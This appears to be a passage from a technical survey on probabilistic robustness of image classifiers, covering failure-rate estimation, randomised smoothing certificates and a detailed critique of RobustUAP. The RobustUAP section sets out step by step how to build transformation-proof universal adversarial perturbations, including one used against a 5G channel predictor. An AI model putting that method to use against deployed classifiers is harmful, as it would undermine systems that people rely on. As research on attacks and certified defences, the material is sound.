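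One test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had formally proved that 172 of 500 stated properties could fail and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Ordinary sampling with ten billion random draws took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest failures. On a larger image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with ordinary sampling.

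A run that reaches zero also produces varied inputs on which the network fails. For a classifier, these are adversarial examples, and any one proves that a failure exists. The estimated probability is not a certificate, however, because it has no stated chance of error. The random steps may not spread the copies evenly, and the procedure can miss a small, isolated region of failures if nearby scores don't indicate it. To keep the search from running forever, Webb and colleagues stop it when the estimate falls below a chosen floor and then report a rate of zero. They warn that the method may be unsuitable against a deliberate adversary, who could use an input from a region less probable than the floor. Their image tests used random pixel changes, but the method accepts other distributions, including random angles and shifts.

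Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a different way to concentrate on rare failures. Their algorithm uses abstract interpretation, a technique for approximating everything a program can do, to find a set of regions that contains every possible failure. It then uses importance sampling, drawing mostly from those regions and correcting for how improbable they are. If the regions hold one ten-thousandth of the total probability and 1% of the inputs inside them fail, the overall failure rate is one in a million. The paper describes the algorithm but does not test it.

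### How standard and specially trained networks score

In *PRBench*, the largest comparison of trained networks, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies of each test image and simply counted how often the network still gave the correct label. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The stability columns cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

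| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Average stability, noise up to 0.03 | Average stability, noise up to 0.12 | Images at least 99% stable, noise up to 0.03 | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| PGD attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 46.3% |
| Centre of the widest adversarial ball | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 44.0% |

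The standard network is stable under small random noise even though the strongest attack defeats it on every image. Because PGD training also gives high stability, Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate training for probabilistic robustness may have limited practical value. The kind of training Zhao proposed, shown in the last row, gives slightly higher stability but took 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for standard training.

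Leaving out misclassified images favours the less accurate networks. If those images count as failures, the standard network is correct and at least 99% stable under small noise on 85.2% of all test images, compared with 82.2% for the PGD-trained network and 89.4% for the network trained on random noise. At the larger noise size, PGD training still does much better than standard training. The benchmark can also miss rare failures because it uses only 100 draws per image, and an image that passes all 100 could still have a failure rate of almost 3%.

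The benchmark tests only pixel noise, and the ranking can reverse for other changes. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) used the *CC-Cert* bound to certify networks at a failure probability below one in a thousand, on 100 test images from each of three datasets. On photographs of faces, where a generative model varied attributes such as a smile, the paper certified 50% of the images for a standard ResNet-18 and 2% for one trained on adversarial attacks. The figures were 58% and 28% on flowers, and 26% and 0% on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as fog. Adding examples of the corruptions to the training data raised the standard network's result to 86%, but the adversarially trained network reached only 1%.

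He and Chen attribute the difference to a mismatch between pixel noise and how natural images vary. The measure may also contribute, because *CC-Cert* requires the scores to move by less than half the gap between the top two. A network with less confident scores will therefore receive fewer certificates even if its labels are just as stable.

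## Randomised smoothing, which turns a sampled probability into a certified radius

Even if a network gives an image the same label under 99% of random changes, an attacker may still find one of the other 1%. Randomised smoothing deals with this by replacing the network's single prediction with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the image. The winning label's share of the vote determines a distance within which no perturbation can change the result.

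### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any network, known here as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g assigns to an image x the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the label c with the largest Pr[ f(x + η) = c ]

The noise η is Gaussian, with an independent draw for every pixel value and a standard deviation of σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same label to every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

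r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity stays below its mean plus 2.33 standard deviations 99% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Earlier guarantees for smoothed classifiers, including one derived from differential privacy, gave smaller radii.

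A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.0 can change one pixel value by the full range of 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each. The panda perturbation changes about 150,000 values by 0.007 of that range, which gives it an L2 norm of about 2.7, so a certified radius of 1.16 would not cover it.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

Suppose there are only two labels, "panda" and "gibbon", and an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, so that the noisy copies are centred on x + δ. The defender knows only that f labels 99% of the copies around x as "panda". The guarantee therefore has to hold for every classifier with that property, including the one that labels the fewest copies around x + δ as "panda".

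That worst classifier must assign "panda" to a region that contains 99% of the noise around x but as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. For any image z, the ratio of the second noise density to the first is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore assigns "panda" to the images with the smallest ratios until "panda" reaches 99%, and "gibbon" to the rest. These "panda" images fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same 99% would replace some of them with images that have higher ratios, so "panda" would get more votes after the shift. The argument is close to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test for telling two distributions apart.

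In the direction of δ, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, so the boundary lies at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. In the example this is 1.16. After the shift, the share of votes for "panda" is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. A perturbation of norm 0.5 leaves "panda" at least 90.8% of the votes, and one of norm 1.0 leaves it at least 62.8%. At 1.16 the worst case is a tie. With more than two labels, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius formula.

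Nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because f could be a half-space classifier. The true radius may well be larger for a network with curved boundaries.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On an image with 150,000 values and σ = 0.5, its typical L2 norm is 194, about 167 times the radius in the example. Almost all of the noise is perpendicular to δ, so the radius depends on σ and not on the noise's total size.

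### What a finite sample allows

Sampling enters because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. They then classify 100,000 new copies and compute an exact one-sided lower limit on p_A, with an error chance of 0.001. The second set has to be new because the first has already influenced the choice of label. They set p_B to its largest possible value, one minus the lower limit, which reduces the formula to

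r = σ · Φ⁻¹(lower limit on p_A)

If the lower limit is 50% or less, the procedure abstains.

When 99,000 of 100,000 copies receive the winning label, the sampling margin reduces the radius of 1.16 by less than 2%. When 99 of 100 do, it reduces the radius to 0.67. Even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius, because the lower limit on p_A stays below 100%. The table shows this maximum radius for σ = 0.5 and an error chance of 0.001.

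| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

A base classifier that labelled every possible image "panda" would have an infinite true radius, yet sampling 100,000 noisy copies would certify a radius of only 1.91. Increasing σ raises this cap on the certified radius proportionally, but the base classifier then has to recognise noisier images.

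Setting p_B to one minus p_A gives a smaller radius than necessary when several labels share the remaining votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with both probabilities can certify an image even when p_A is below one half. For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10, this formula gives a radius of 0.29, while the shorter one cannot certify any radius. Using both probabilities requires a separate upper limit on p_B, so the allowed chance of error has to cover two estimates.

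### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers every perturbation smaller than r, including any that an attacker with full knowledge of the network finds by optimisation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as converting a probabilistic separation between classes into a deterministic guarantee over a ball. In practice, the guarantee can fail because p_A is estimated from samples. At the usual setting, the lower limit on p_A is too high in at most one run in 1,000, and the stated radius may then be too large. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images could produce an average of up to 50 false certificates.

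*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a deterministic alternative, argues that even this error rate is unacceptable where security is critical, and that reducing it would take significantly more noisy copies. But the increase is modest. For a unanimous vote, lowering the chance of error from one in 1,000 to one in a million takes exactly twice as many copies for the same radius, though no number of copies brings that chance to zero.

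The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. Within the radius, f may label an altered image "gibbon" even though the vote over noisy copies of that image is still "panda", so certifying g and then deploying f provides no guarantee. The theorem also doesn't require the winning label to be correct, which is why attackers can use it too.

The deployed system must therefore take a vote for every image, and that vote also relies on a random sample of noisy copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to predict an image's label from 100 noisy copies and 110 seconds to certify an image. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change g's label but may be able to make the system abstain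 by bringing the vote close to a tie.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy. With ResNet-50 networks trained on noisy images, Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. Their certified accuracy, the share of images that the procedure labels correctly and certifies to a given radius, was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. A network trained only on clean images usually does much worse, because noisy images are very different from its training data.

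### Noise on the parameters of a transformation

Rotating or brightening an image can change most of its pixel values substantially, so the L2 distance from the original is often far larger than any radius that smoothing can certify. But a rotation has only one parameter, its angle, and a shift has two. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) adds the noise to such parameters where possible.

For shifts, the smoothed classifier takes a vote over randomly shifted copies of the image. If an attacker has already moved the image five pixels to the right, those five pixels are added to every random shift. This only moves the centre of the noise, as δ did above, so the half-space argument gives a radius in pixels. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 10 pixels along each axis and 99% of votes go to one label, the radius is about 23 pixels.

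This works because two shifts in a row equal one larger shift, if the software fills the border with a reflection of the image. Two Gaussian blurs also combine into one, and their squared widths add up. Blur cannot be negative, so Li and colleagues draw its noise from an exponential distribution, which can give a wider certified range than Gaussian noise.

Brightness and contrast need more care. If a transformation adds b to every pixel value and then multiplies by e^k, applying it with (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

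e^(k₁+k₂) · ( x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂ )

The result is still a single change of brightness and contrast, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness change. An attacker who changes the contrast therefore changes the spread of the brightness noise as well as its centre. *TSS* corrects the vote probabilities for this before computing the range.

Rotation and scaling do not compose in this way. A rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on the pixel grid, so software interpolates between neighbouring values, and two rotations of 15 degrees produce a slightly different image from one of 30. For these transformations, Li and colleagues return to adding Gaussian noise to the pixels. They rotate the image to a series of evenly spaced angles, 556 in one CIFAR-10 setting, and compute a certified radius around each copy. They then prove that the image at every angle in between is less than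 the smallest certified radius away from one of the copies.

They bound these distances by measuring them at 200 finer steps in each gap and adding an allowance for how much the distance could grow between steps. They calculate the allowance from the pixel values, and the finer steps don't require running the network. The resulting certificate covers every angle in the range, subject to sampling error in the votes.

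The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet images. The attack columns show accuracy under the stronger of two searches for a harmful transformation.

| Transformation | Certified accuracy | Smoothed classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
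| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Smoothing helped greatly against blur, brightness and contrast, where the noise acts on the parameters. It barely improved accuracy under attack against rotation, and the ordinary network did better against scaling, although that network had no certificate. Pixel noise makes every image harder to recognise, and on ImageNet this harm roughly cancelled or outweighed the benefit. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees was 63.6%, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 21.4% under attack.

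*PRoA* certified 54% of ImageNet images for the same range of rotations, but it used an ordinary network and allowed up to 5% of the angles to fail, while *TSS* allows none to fail.

Some transformations have no convenient formula at all, such as zoom blur or pixelation. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the transformation. One part of it encodes the transformation's parameters, another encodes the image, and a third turns the sum of the two codes into a transformed image. The method adds noise of size σ₁ to the parameters and extra noise of size σ₂ to the sum. The radius is

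r = ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ) / (2M), with M = max √( 1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂² )

Here D measures how far the imitated transformation is from composing neatly, and the maximum is over the allowed parameters. If D is zero, the formula reduces to that of Cohen and colleagues.

Hao and colleagues used *GSmooth* to certify 44.6% of CIFAR-10 images for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur, none of which *TSS* covers. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, *TSS* certified more images, 70.6% compared with 65.6%. *GSmooth* also depends on the accuracy of the imitation, because its radius shrinks in proportion to the second network's largest error, and it requires the true maximum M. If a numerical search underestimates either the error or M, the radius will be too large, and the stated probability of sampling error does not account for that.

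### Results from 2025 and 2026

The highest recent ImageNet figures for L2 perturbations come from putting a denoiser in front of the classifier. The denoiser is a diffusion model, normally used to generate images, which estimates the noise in each copy and removes it in a single step. The vote and the radius formula stay the same, because the denoiser and the classifier are treated together as the base classifier.

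Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that errors in the noise estimate produce images unlike the classifier's training images. They used gradient steps similar to PGD to find noise that causes especially harmful errors, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet.

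| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Denoising, classifier trained on random noise | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Denoising, classifier trained on harmful noise | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Progress since 2019 has been substantial, but the differences between the last two rows are uncertain because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images. For 74 successes out of 100, the 95% exact confidence interval is 64% to 82%. At a radius of 3.0, just large enough to cover a perturbation the size of the panda's, more than two thirds of the images still have no correct certificate.

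On CIFAR-10, they certified 62.8% at radius 0.5, below the 63.4% they list for a 2019 method. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports gains of up to 6.4% over standard diffusion denoising on the same dataset.

These comparisons usually use the best σ for each radius, but a deployed system has to use a single σ for all of them. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) instead use one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level σ for each image and a second to classify the image with that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, because the choice of σ might change beyond the first classifier's radius. The two classifiers' error probabilities add up. Sun and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

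On ImageNet, their system certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. A denoising classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better up to radius 1.5, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%, but certified nothing at 2.0, because with the 10,000 copies used in these tests, even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.60.

Some papers rank methods by average certified radius, which can mislead. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Sun, Mao and colleagues proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. A classifier that labels every image "panda" is correct on all images of pandas, and its certified radius on those images grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases.

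Computing time remains a practical obstacle. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images, with 100,000 copies of each, at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices, along with higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing. The method replaces most runs of the network with a linear approximation around the image and draws samples from a distribution fitted to that approximation.

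The exact interval bounds the winning probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the network's p_A. The derivation assumes small noise, but smoothing uses large noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically has an L2 norm of about 28, even on a small CIFAR-10 image. The resulting radius is an estimate, not a certificate, unless it accounts for a proven bound on the approximation error.

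## Building the bound into the search for a transformation-proof perturbation

Xu and Singh's method, RobustUAP, builds one perturbation meant to change the labels of most images even after the perturbation itself has been rotated, shifted or changed in contrast. The method samples during the optimisation of the attack to decide when the attack works well enough to stop improving it, whereas a defender using randomised smoothing samples noisy copies after training to certify a classifier. Xu and Singh first described RobustUAP in 2022 and published the final version in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

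### The objective

RobustUAP searches for the perturbation u that maximises

E over τ [ E over x [ 1{ f(x + τ(u)) ≠ f(x) } ] ], subject to ‖u‖ < ε

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. The inner average, over images x, gives the universal success rate of one transformed copy of u, and the outer average is over the random transformations τ. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses only the outer average, for a single image, while the original work on universal perturbations uses only the inner one, for an unchanged pattern. Using both makes the search computationally demanding, because 2,000 training images and 738 transformations give almost 1.5 million combinations.

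This objective does not include the threshold γ, so it would favour perturbation A over B in the earlier invented example. RobustUAP uses γ only when testing whether to keep optimising.

The objective also has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to u usually changes no labels. Xu and Singh therefore replace the count with cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives the image's original label. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.3.

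Raising this loss does not always change more labels. The loss rises at a rate of 1 − p as the original label's raw score falls, where p is the probability the network computes from the raw scores for that label. For an image that still has its original label with p = 0.99, the rate is only 0.01, while for one that already has a wrong label, with p = 0.05, it is 0.95. Much of each gradient step may therefore go into images on which the attack has already succeeded.

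The gradient must also pass through the transformation. When software rotates a pattern, it computes each new value as a weighted average of up to four old ones, and the same weights carry the gradient back to the corresponding entries of u. The optimisation cannot include transformations without a usable gradient, a limitation Xu and Singh acknowledge.

### Inside the loop

Setting both the accuracy level and the error chance to 0.05 gives the sample size of 738 derived earlier from Hoeffding's inequality. The main experiments use a threshold γ of 0.6 and a target robust success rate of 95%. The algorithm starts with u = 0 and proceeds as follows.

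1. Take the next batch of training images and draw 738 random transformations.
2. Estimate the robust success rate of u on this batch, using 738 new draws. If the estimate meets the target, move on to the next batch.
3. Otherwise, set a correction Δ to zero. Compute the average loss of u + Δ over all combinations of the batch's images and the transformations from step 1, then update the correction by projected gradient descent (PGD): Δ ← Π[ Δ + α · sign(∇L) ].
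4. Estimate the robust success rate of u + Δ on the batch, again with new draws. Repeat step 3 until the estimate meets the target, up to a maximum of 40 updates.
5. Replace u with Π[ u + Δ ] and go to the next batch.
6. After the last batch, estimate the robust success rate on the whole training set. Stop if it meets the target. Otherwise go through the batches again, up to a maximum of five passes.

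The published pseudocode reverses the comparison in both stopping tests, so each loop would end when the estimate is below the target. The paper's text describes the tests correctly.

For a batch of 32 images, a transformed copy of the perturbation passes the threshold if it changes at least 20 labels. The batch meets the target if at least 702 of the 738 copies pass. Each gradient is an average over all 23,616 image-transformation pairs.

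All the updates for a batch use the same 738 transformations, but each check draws new ones, so a correction that works only on the transformations used for its gradient will tend to fail the check. The updates and checks use the same 32 images, though, so a correction can still overfit to those images. The check on the whole training set at the end of each pass partly guards against this.

The algorithm also applies the norm limit slightly inconsistently. It shrinks the correction Δ to the limit but checks u + Δ before shrinking the sum, which can have up to twice the allowed norm. A batch can therefore meet the target with a larger perturbation than the one the algorithm keeps. The check at the end of each pass, however, uses the perturbation after shrinking.

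### How little the bound does

Xu and Singh present the probabilistic bound as the main difference between RobustUAP and simpler methods, which they criticise for not estimating how a perturbation performs on transformations outside the sample. However, the algorithm uses the bound only to set the number of transformations it samples, and computes the gradient entirely from the ordinary loss.

The stopping test uses the plain proportion of successful draws, without subtracting the margin of error. If the loop required the proportion minus the margin to be at least 95%, then with a margin of 5 percentage points it could stop only when all 738 draws succeeded. The bound therefore affects the algorithm only by setting the number of draws.

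The estimate affects the search indirectly. The algorithm skips batches that meet the target and updates the perturbation only on batches where too many transformed copies fall below the threshold. This brings the search somewhat closer to optimizing the robust success rate than the objective alone would. A rough estimate from fewer draws could serve the same purpose.

### The methods it competed with

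Xu and Singh compared RobustUAP with three other methods. One was the original algorithm for universal perturbations, which ignores transformations. Another goes through the training images in the same way, but for each image it finds the smallest addition to the perturbation that works under random transformations, which amounts to running EOT on one image at a time.

The strongest competitor was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, where each update keeps part of the previous one. It maximises the same double average as RobustUAP but makes only one update per batch. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) credits Shafahi and colleagues with introducing SGD for ordinary universal perturbations. Training through random transformations is still used. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), for example, optimises a universal perturbation while randomly rotating,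 rescaling, shifting and flipping the perturbed images and covering parts of them with rectangular patches.

In the ImageNet experiments, Xu and Singh attacked Inception-v3, an image classifier from 2015, with an L2 limit of 100, measured after rescaling the pixel values for the network. If they used the common ImageNet scaling, this limit would allow a typical pixel value to change by about 11 levels out of 255, roughly six times as much as in the panda image. They built each perturbation from 2,000 images and tested it on 1,000. They applied all the transformations to the perturbation alone.

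### Results on ImageNet

The table gives robust success rates at the 60% threshold. For the last column, Xu and Singh limited RobustUAP to the computing time that SGD used.

| Random changes to the perturbation | Original algorithm | Robust step for each image | SGD | RobustUAP | RobustUAP in SGD's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 2.9% | 69.9% | 93.2% | 72.9% |
| Shift up to 2 pixels | 35.9% | 38.8% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
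| Scale 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, small brightness change | 22.3% | 43.7% | 85.4% | 96.1% | 86.3% |
| Rotation 10°, shift 2 pixels, shear 2%, scale 2%, contrast 2%, small brightness change | 0.0% | 2.9% | 63.1% | 86.4% | 72.0% |

Including transformations in the optimisation makes the largest difference. On the hardest mixture, in the last row, SGD raises the rate from 0.0% to 63.1%, and RobustUAP adds another 23.3 percentage points. Against small shifts, which SGD already handles well, RobustUAP adds only one percentage point.

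The threshold magnifies the differences between the methods. On the hardest mixture, RobustUAP changed 75.3% of labels on average and SGD 64.8%, a gap of 10.5 points. SGD's average is so close to the 60% threshold that many of its transformed copies fall just below it. With a threshold of 50%, the robust success rates are 95.1% for RobustUAP and 82.5% for SGD. At 70%, they are 59.2% and 38.8%. RobustUAP leads at every threshold, but its own success rate depends heavily on which one is used.

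Results also vary between runs. When Xu and Singh built each perturbation ten times, the standard deviation on the hardest mixture was 2.8 points for RobustUAP and 8.6 for SGD. RobustUAP varied less than SGD on every ImageNet mixture except small shifts. The main results probably come from single runs, because each percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 103, as the figures for random noise did, and averages of ten runs rarely would. The 23.3-point gap is about 2.6 times the combined standard deviation, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, though its exact size is uncertain.

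The advantage holds on other networks, but its size varies. On the hardest mixture, RobustUAP led SGD by 26.2 points on CaffeNet, 16.4 on a vision transformer (ViT) and 10.5 on MobileNet, all trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the lead was 21.3 points on VGG16 and 13.0 on ResNet-18. Neither method worked well on handwritten digits, where RobustUAP's rate was 31.2% and SGD's was 25.2%.

Xu and Singh also tried to make the classifier mistake one chosen category for another. In getting toy poodles classified as Maltese dogs, RobustUAP reached 99.8% and SGD 99.1%. Getting perfume classified as padlocks was harder, with rates of 76.4% and 63.8%.

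Perturbations designed to survive transformations are somewhat less effective when no transformation is applied. When Xu and Singh added each perturbation exactly as computed, RobustUAP changed 91.3% of ImageNet labels and SGD changed 85.6%, compared with 95.5% for the original algorithm.

In practice, the image may be transformed as well as the perturbation. RobustUAP had a robust success rate of 91.2% when the image and the perturbation received separate random transformations from the hardest mixture, and 87.3% when both received the same transformation. Both rates are higher than the 86.4% for transforming the perturbation alone. Xu and Singh attribute the increase to the network making more mistakes on transformed images, even without an attack.

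### Computing time

RobustUAP took an average of 118 minutes to build a perturbation for the hardest ImageNet mixture, compared with 32 for SGD, 37 for the original algorithm and 43 for the method with a robust step for each image. Xu and Singh attribute most of the extra time to estimating robustness repeatedly. They argue that the delay matters little because an attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance and only has to do it once.

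The extra time accounts for much of the improvement. When RobustUAP is limited to the 32 minutes that SGD takes, it leads by 8.9 points on the hardest mixture, by 3.0 on rotations, and by less than one point on each of the other two mixtures. All of these gaps are within about one standard deviation across runs, so the experiments do not clearly show that RobustUAP is better with equal running time.

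SGD gained little from more time, however. Xu and Singh ran it for 1,250 steps instead of its usual 250 or so, which took about as long as RobustUAP, and its robust success rate levelled off at around 65%. Stopping too soon therefore can't be the only reason SGD did worse. Xu and Singh do not report using the extra time to average each SGD step over more transformations.

### Preparing for unknown transformations

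In the experiments so far, the attacker knew which transformations would occur. When Xu and Singh trained perturbations on one set of transformations and tested them on the hardest mixture, the robust success rate depended strongly on the training set. It was 69.5% after training on rotations of up to 20 degrees, 24.6% after training on two-pixel shifts, and 86.4% after training on the hardest mixture itself.

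For an attacker who does not know what will happen to the perturbation, the RobustUAP paper proposes training on generic changes. These come from PRIME, a method that Modas and colleagues developed in 2022 to make classifiers more robust by varying their training images with random filters, warping and colour changes. For each draw, RobustUAP applied up to three changes in succession, each chosen at random from these types.

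The table compares this generic training with training on the hardest mixture from the previous table, and with training on simulated fog. The figures are robust success rates on ImageNet at the 60% threshold.

| Random changes at test time | Trained on generic changes | Trained on the hardest mixture | Trained on fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic changes | 68.4% | 10.1% | 1.5% |
| Hardest mixture | 58.3% | 86.4% | 0.1% |
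| Gaussian noise | 72.1% | 91.2% | 10.2% |
| Glass blur | 75.2% | 31.4% | 7.6% |
| Fog | 78.8% | 70.1% | 95.2% |
| Contrast | 90.4% | 94.1% | 12.6% |
| Pixelation | 69.2% | 30.5% | 2.8% |
| JPEG compression | 73.3% | 37.3% | 3.9% |

Generic training gives the most even results. Its lowest rate in any test was 58.3%, while the perturbation trained on fog failed almost completely against most other changes. In the full comparison of 15 common image corruptions, generic training did better against 11, and training on the hardest mixture did better against four, including noise and contrast.

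Some of these corruptions resemble the transformations used in training. A random filter can blur an image much as a camera does, so success against blur is less surprising than success against JPEG compression. Xu and Singh do not give results for SGD trained on the same generic transformations, so the success against a wide range of corruptions may come mostly from the choice of transformations rather than from RobustUAP.

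Xu and Singh ran all their image experiments in software because they lacked the equipment to print high-resolution transparent stickers. In their one physical experiment, they used radio signals to attack FIRE, a neural network that predicts the state of a 5G radio channel, after modelling how transmission would distort the perturbation. The robust perturbation lowered the median signal-to-noise ratio of the predicted channel by 4.06 decibels, compared with 1.91 decibels for an ordinary universal perturbation and 1.84 decibels for random noise.

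### Transfer and resistant networks

An attacker without access to the target network may have to build the perturbation on a different one. On the hardest ImageNet mixture, a perturbation built on Inception-v3 had a robust success rate of 65.2% against MobileNet and 35.1% against the ViT. One built on the ViT had a rate of 41.2% against Inception-v3 and 32.4% against MobileNet. The low rates come from transferring perturbations between different designs. The ViT was no harder to attack directly, and a perturbation built on it had a rate of 88.5% against the same network.

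Training a network on transformed images gives it little protection against these perturbations. Xu and Singh trained Inception-v3 further on images rotated by up to 20 degrees, then built a new perturbation for that network. The robust success rate under the same range of rotations was 81.3%, compared with 93.2% for the original network. Further training on rotated photographs does not train the network to ignore an added pattern.

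Networks trained against worst-case attacks are far more resistant. On CIFAR-10, RobustUAP perturbations under the hardest mixture changed 76.4% of labels on average on an ordinary VGG16. They changed only 2.6% and 3.1% on two highly ranked networks from RobustBench, a leaderboard for such training, and 7.6% on DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classification. The original algorithm changed 0.0% on all three.

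A universal perturbation must work as an ordinary adversarial perturbation on most images, but these networks resist even perturbations computed for a single image. Xu and Singh reply that engineers seldom deploy networks trained this way, because the training reduces accuracy.

Xu and Singh therefore tried training VGG16 on CIFAR-10 against a batch-by-batch version of RobustUAP. Training took 12 minutes, and the network reached 90.1% accuracy, with RobustUAP achieving a robust success rate of 0.4% against it. Standard adversarial training took 48 minutes and gave 83.5% accuracy and a robust success rate of 0.2%. They call the experiment preliminary. It measures resistance only to this kind of attack, and the network may still be vulnerable to perturbations computed separately for each image.

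Xu and Singh have also worked on provable defences. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024), they trained networks for certified accuracy against universal perturbations and reported the best results on that measure at the time.

### Which part produces the gain

RobustUAP differs from the SGD baseline in several ways. It makes up to 40 updates on each batch instead of one, and these updates use only the sign of the gradient and have no momentum. It skips batches that already meet the target. It may also average each gradient over more transformations, since Xu and Singh say only that SGD used "a large number". An ablation, which removes one component at a time, could show which differences matter.

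The paper's only ablation of this kind compares optimisers for the baseline. On the hardest ImageNet mixture, SGD reached 63.1%, Adagrad 62.3%, Adamax 60.1%, Adam 59.7% and RMSProp 58.3%, so a different standard optimiser would not have closed the gap. The comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the bound, the inner loop or the sample size.

The published timings make the sample sizes harder to establish. With 738 transformations and 36 seconds for each batch of 32 images, checking all 63 batches once takes about 38 minutes, and the check on all 2,000 training images takes another 38. That leaves 42 of RobustUAP's 118 minutes for updates. Each update takes at least 36 seconds to run the network on the same number of combinations, plus 36 for the check that follows, so RobustUAP could have made only about 35 updates in a single pass. This is possible only if many of the batches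 met the target without an update. With 103 transformations, the number suggested by the published success rates, RobustUAP would have had time for five passes and up to 390 updates.

SGD took 250 steps in 32 minutes, or about 7.7 seconds per step. With batches of 32, that is enough time to run the network on at most about 160 transformations per step, even if no time went to computing gradients. If RobustUAP used 738 transformations, its sample was more than four times as large as SGD's, and less noisy gradients could explain part of its lead. If it used 103, the two samples may have been similar in size, and the inner loop is the more likely explanation.

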